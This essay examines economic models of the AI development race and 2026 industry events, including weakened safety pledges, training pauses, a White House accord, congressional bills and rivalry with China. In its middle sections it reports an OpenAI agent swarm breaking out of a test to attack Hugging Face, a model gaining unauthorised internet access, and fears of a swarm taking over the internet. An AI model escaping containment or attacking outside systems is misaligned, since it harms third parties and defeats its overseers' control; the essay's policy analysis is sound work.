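The companies that make these agents compete for far more than vending machine profits, and several of their leaders think the technology could cause a catastrophe. Economists have modelled how such a race affects companies' caution, and the events of 2026 allow a first comparison between those models and what companies do.

### Why more rivals might mean less caution

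*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind which team succeeds, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

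Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If there are *n* teams and skill ranges from 0 to *µ*, each team chooses:

*s* = *µ* / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1

Safety falls as more teams compete to build AI. A team that cuts corners on safety makes its own victory more dangerous, but with more rivals it is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about that danger.

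The table shows the chance of disaster when *e* is 0.5. When skill matters little, *µ* is 1, so a team can make up for any lack of skill by abandoning safety. When skill matters a lot, *µ* is 6.

| What each team knows | Skill matters little: 2 teams | 5 teams | Skill matters a lot: 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
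| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Extra rivals make the race safer in one case, where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team rarely beats four others. The model also suggests that the race is safest when teams know least about skill levels, which is worrying for the AI industry because its products get new public rankings every few weeks.

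In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They assume that the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at a wide range of mental tasks, wins an enormous prize but might cause a catastrophe if it has been careless. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed. Beyond a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

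A company can rationally race to build AGI even if it fears a catastrophe, as a small invented example shows. Two equally good companies think AGI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each would lose 20. If it goes well, the winner gains 10. A company that races can expect 0.25 × 10 − 0.5 × 20, or −7.5. If it drops out and its rival builds AGI anyway, it can expect −10. Both would be better off if both stopped.

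The companies would still race if the catastrophe were worse. If each company stood to lose 200, racing would be worth −97.5 and dropping out −100, so racing would still be better by 2.5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this its main point: the catastrophe hits every company alike, whether or not it races, so it cancels out of each company's decision. But that holds only if dropping out doesn't reduce the risk. If dropping out cut the risk from 50 to 45 per cent, a company facing a loss of 200 could expect −90 by leaving, compared with −97.5 by racing, and would leave.

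### When companies would slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can speed up or pause at any moment. A disaster can happen only while the leading company is ahead of what safety research can handle. Both companies race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high, because racing forever is then no longer in their interest. At risk levels in between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

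The companies in this model care only about their own profits, so they may accept a very high risk of disaster. Suppose that profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both race and by 10 per cent when both keep to the speed of safety research, and that the danger is the same however far they get ahead of that research. They would then prefer racing together unless the risk of disaster exceeded about 10 per cent a year, a level of risk that few people outside the companies would accept.

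Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company can build up a hidden lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about rivals made things worse, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to each other as real companies can. Openness about unreleased models therefore probably helps.

Competition can even delay the release of AI products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a company may hold back a product to let a rival test the danger first. The paper predicts a rush to release when companies' systems are very similar.

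*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies going from an AI that automates engineering to one that outdoes the best human experts in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4 per cent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent as assumptions from a scenario by Kokotajlo's team, so they are not forecasts. Gan also sets the strength of the rivalry to match the assumed speed, so the finding that rivalry explains most of the racing is partly built into the model.

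The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the assumed share, the risk would fall only to 54 per cent. If one company slowed down alone, its rivals would slow down by less. The race would slow to the ideal pace if all companies published their discoveries immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. Gan accepts that real publication is slower and less complete, and that foreign rivals would read it too.

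### Money and weakened promises

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. To earn that money back, they must keep customers from moving to a better or cheaper model. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been preparing to sell shares to the public. When their leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, AI shares fell (Martin, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*).

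Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened safety commitments and cited their rivals as a reason. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train a more powerful model unless it already had adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in early 2026, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models if others carried on. OpenAI's 2025 safety rules let it relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards, although it promised to announce any such change and to stay more careful than that developer.

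The companies in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model would reason this way, and the reasoning is partly right. Kaplan's version goes too far, because in both that model and Gan's, rivals respond to one company's caution by slowing down somewhat. The argument is also a convenient excuse, since a company that wants to go faster anyway can always find a rival to blame, and outsiders can't tell whether competition is its real reason.

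Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both companies, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* reports that he left before his stock options vested, so he probably gave up a lot of money. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) casts suspicion on the publicity, because the first accounts to spread his message belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs an Anthropic investor's donations. It adds that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months at most.

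Suspicion about who spread the message is no reason to doubt what he said. But he revealed nothing secret, and he told interviewers that current models could not cause extinction. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence about how either company makes decisions. It had little direct effect on the race because a rich company can easily replace one researcher, though it would struggle to replace hundreds who left together.

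### Pauses and calls for a slower race

In August 2026 OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks, and by early September it was pleading for others to slow down too, as Curi, Mills and Fried report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Then, from 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), training for these models now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds.

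These pauses show both restraint and self-interest. No law required them, and OpenAI gave something up by stopping. But it had also had a serious accident that summer, when a swarm of its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Another escape could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. OpenAI was still in second place in mid-November, which shows that a leading company can stop for a week or two without falling far behind, but not that it could stop for a year.

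Employees had already asked for more. In July, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of AI development. Fudenberg and Koh put the number of signatures at more than 1,300 by late September. Many of the signatories would presumably lose money if AI shares fell, which counts in their favour. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the signatories didn't have to stop working while they waited for governments to act.

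Anthropic's chief executive joined them in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

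His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then agree on safety standards and speed limits with other companies in democratic countries. Finally, governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which is useful but requires little sacrifice. It makes the later steps possible, because a speed limit only works if someone can check that companies are following it.

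Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon backed the call, though their support was less firm than it sounded. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* reports that Altman had told staff he was open to slowing down but worried that competitors would not coordinate. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of a new model but do little about a model that escaped from its developer, as OpenAI's agents did. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares, which is more convincing evidence of support because the company would have to wait for a great deal of money.

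On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring, and report the results to a committee of its board. President Trump called the accord morally binding. It has no penalties and doesn't mention speed, so in Gan's model every company has as much reason to hurry as before.

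### A race to the top

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also push companies towards safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in those practices. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

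The mechanism is believable, since skilled researchers are scarce and some care how their employer behaves. It should work best for practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing test results, and much less well for a decision to delay training a model by six months, because nobody hears about most such decisions. Amodei acknowledges that staying in front gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead, though the public can't measure what it gave up or how much its presence added to the race.

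### Whether ownership rules can resist the market

AI companies have tried to protect their aims from investors by changing who controls the company. OpenAI began as a charity, which kept control when the company took on investors and capped their profits. In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it couldn't stop the staff from leaving or make investors fund a company without them. In 2025 OpenAI removed the profit caps, though the charity kept formal control.

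Anthropic's governance structure gives public shareholders almost no say, according to *Fortune*'s account of the company's October 2026 filing. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees cannot directly hold Anthropic stock. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on nearly everything else. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stakes, which they can do without losing that control. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

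If Anthropic's leaders decided to delay a model, shareholders couldn't vote them out. That is a real protection, and companies that want quick profits don't usually set up a trust. It also suits the founders, who can raise money from the public without answering to it. Shareholders would have no more power to stop a reckless decision than a cautious one.

Voting rules that limit investors' control let a company's leaders choose a slower pace, but they don't protect the company from the financial consequences. Customers can still switch to a rival's model, and Anthropic needs their money to pay for computers. Investors who can't vote can still sell their shares, which makes it harder to raise more capital and lowers the value of employees' equity.

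### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who used to run AI policy in Trump's White House, answered the September call by telling the companies to go ahead and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post. Sacks regards Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly that needs nobody's permission to slow down. If they first insist on regulations of their own choosing, he will see that as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the officials who are supposed to regulate it. He adds that customers want predictable AI, so trading some power for reliability is good business.

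Townhall cites as a precedent America's Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major one. Audits could similarly protect established AI companies from new competitors, because they cost about the same whatever a company's size. A $20 million audit would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Townhall would prefer to make companies liable for the harm their products do, a cost that rises with the harm.

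The companies' motives deserve suspicion, because slowing AI development would suit whichever company was ahead at the time. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing down.

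Sacks's test is less decisive than it looks, though, because a company that sincerely feared disaster and one that wanted to shut out competitors would both ask for a rule that covered everybody. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says companies may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to keep pace with rivals. A company's refusal to slow down on its own therefore doesn't prove that its fear is fake. Two companies slowing down would not have been enough by November either, when Google had almost caught up with OpenAI.

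Sacks also contradicts himself. He tells the companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence, yet complains that they want to suspend competition law to form a cartel. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. It is reasonable for Amodei to want the government involved, and for voters to want officials rather than the companies to write the terms. Lawmakers could avoid harming start-ups by applying the rules only to developers that spend billions on training. That would still cover Meta, which competes with the leaders by giving models away.

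### What Congress could change

In early December 2026 Congress had three major proposals before it, none of them law. According to the newsletter *Transformer*, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would do to the race:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
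- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow.

Requiring approval before release reduces the advantage of finishing first, because a rival can catch up while the leader waits. But companies could still build whatever they like in private, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release. Hugging Face was not the customer in that test, so making companies liable to third parties would address this kind of harm, which customers have no reason to punish. Liability would work badly for the largest disasters, because a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage and nobody would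 be left to sue after human extinction.

Only the third proposal deals directly with speed, as the fish farmers' $300 fine did with filters. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the whole race lasts in Gan's scenario. Amodei has since proposed a milder limit, under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Ten such waits would add 20 to 30 months.

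Other remedies would change who competes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the race can become safer if companies merge, or if a cautious public project gives private developers a reason to be more careful. They also find that restricting computing power can backfire, because when only a few companies are left, extra resources may go into safety as well as speed. But merging concentrates power, so a country that reduced five developers to one would make the race safer and the winner much more powerful.

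### Rivalry with China

A limit on AI development in one country doesn't bind the others. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese companies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The reasoning is that a country with an eight-month lead can use some of that time for safety. But export controls also give China a reason to hurry and make an offer of cooperation look like a trick. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's suspicion is understandable, since the plan would require it to agree to stay second.

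Trump also refused to slow down, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in a post quoted by Mills. *Against racing to AGI*, a draft paper Leonard Dung co-wrote, argues that this attitude is a mistake even for a selfish country, because the risk is greater and the winner gains less than people who hold it assume, and because there are alternatives to racing.

The economist Kenneth Rogoff adds a reason to doubt the value of winning in Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine*. If China can eventually copy or steal every American breakthrough, any lead the United States gains by racing will be temporary. An American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, since there would be fewer breakthroughs to copy. China would still narrow the gap, and an American president would have to explain that to voters. The two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI accidents,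 which they could use without either falling behind in the race.

### Whether private profit is the cause

Socialists explain the companies' behaviour more simply. Wittekindt (2026), in *Is AI going to kill us all?*, written for the Revolutionary Communist International, says that a few technology monopolies have taken the collective human work that produced AI without paying for it, and now sell it back to the public. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* objects that some of the world's richest men may be deciding everyone's future.

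Much of Jacobin's argument fits the record. Investors expect a return on trillions of dollars, companies have cited their rivals when they weakened their promises, and the public had no vote on any of it. But Jacobin's example is only partly about profit. Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". He could hold that opinion without owning any shares, but his wealth gives it much more influence.

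Wittekindt thinks talk of doom is mostly panic, because he believes today's technology can't improve itself without limit. He is right that no such runaway improvement had happened by late 2026. But he calls self-improvement impossible, and by then AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research.

The obvious objection to the socialists' argument is that states also race to build AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of such a race doesn't involve money. Its teams skimp on safety because they want to win and dislike losing to one another, motives that generals share with shareholders. China is racing even though its Communist Party has tighter control over companies.

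A socialist could answer that these governments race partly on behalf of their industries, and that public ownership would at least remove one layer of competition. In Gan's model, companies under common control would have no prize to fight over and bear the whole risk themselves, so they would choose the slower pace. This is a serious argument, but it works only if the new owner wants to slow down. Nationalising the US AI companies in September 2026 would have transferred control from executives who were asking for a slower race to a president who had just refused one.
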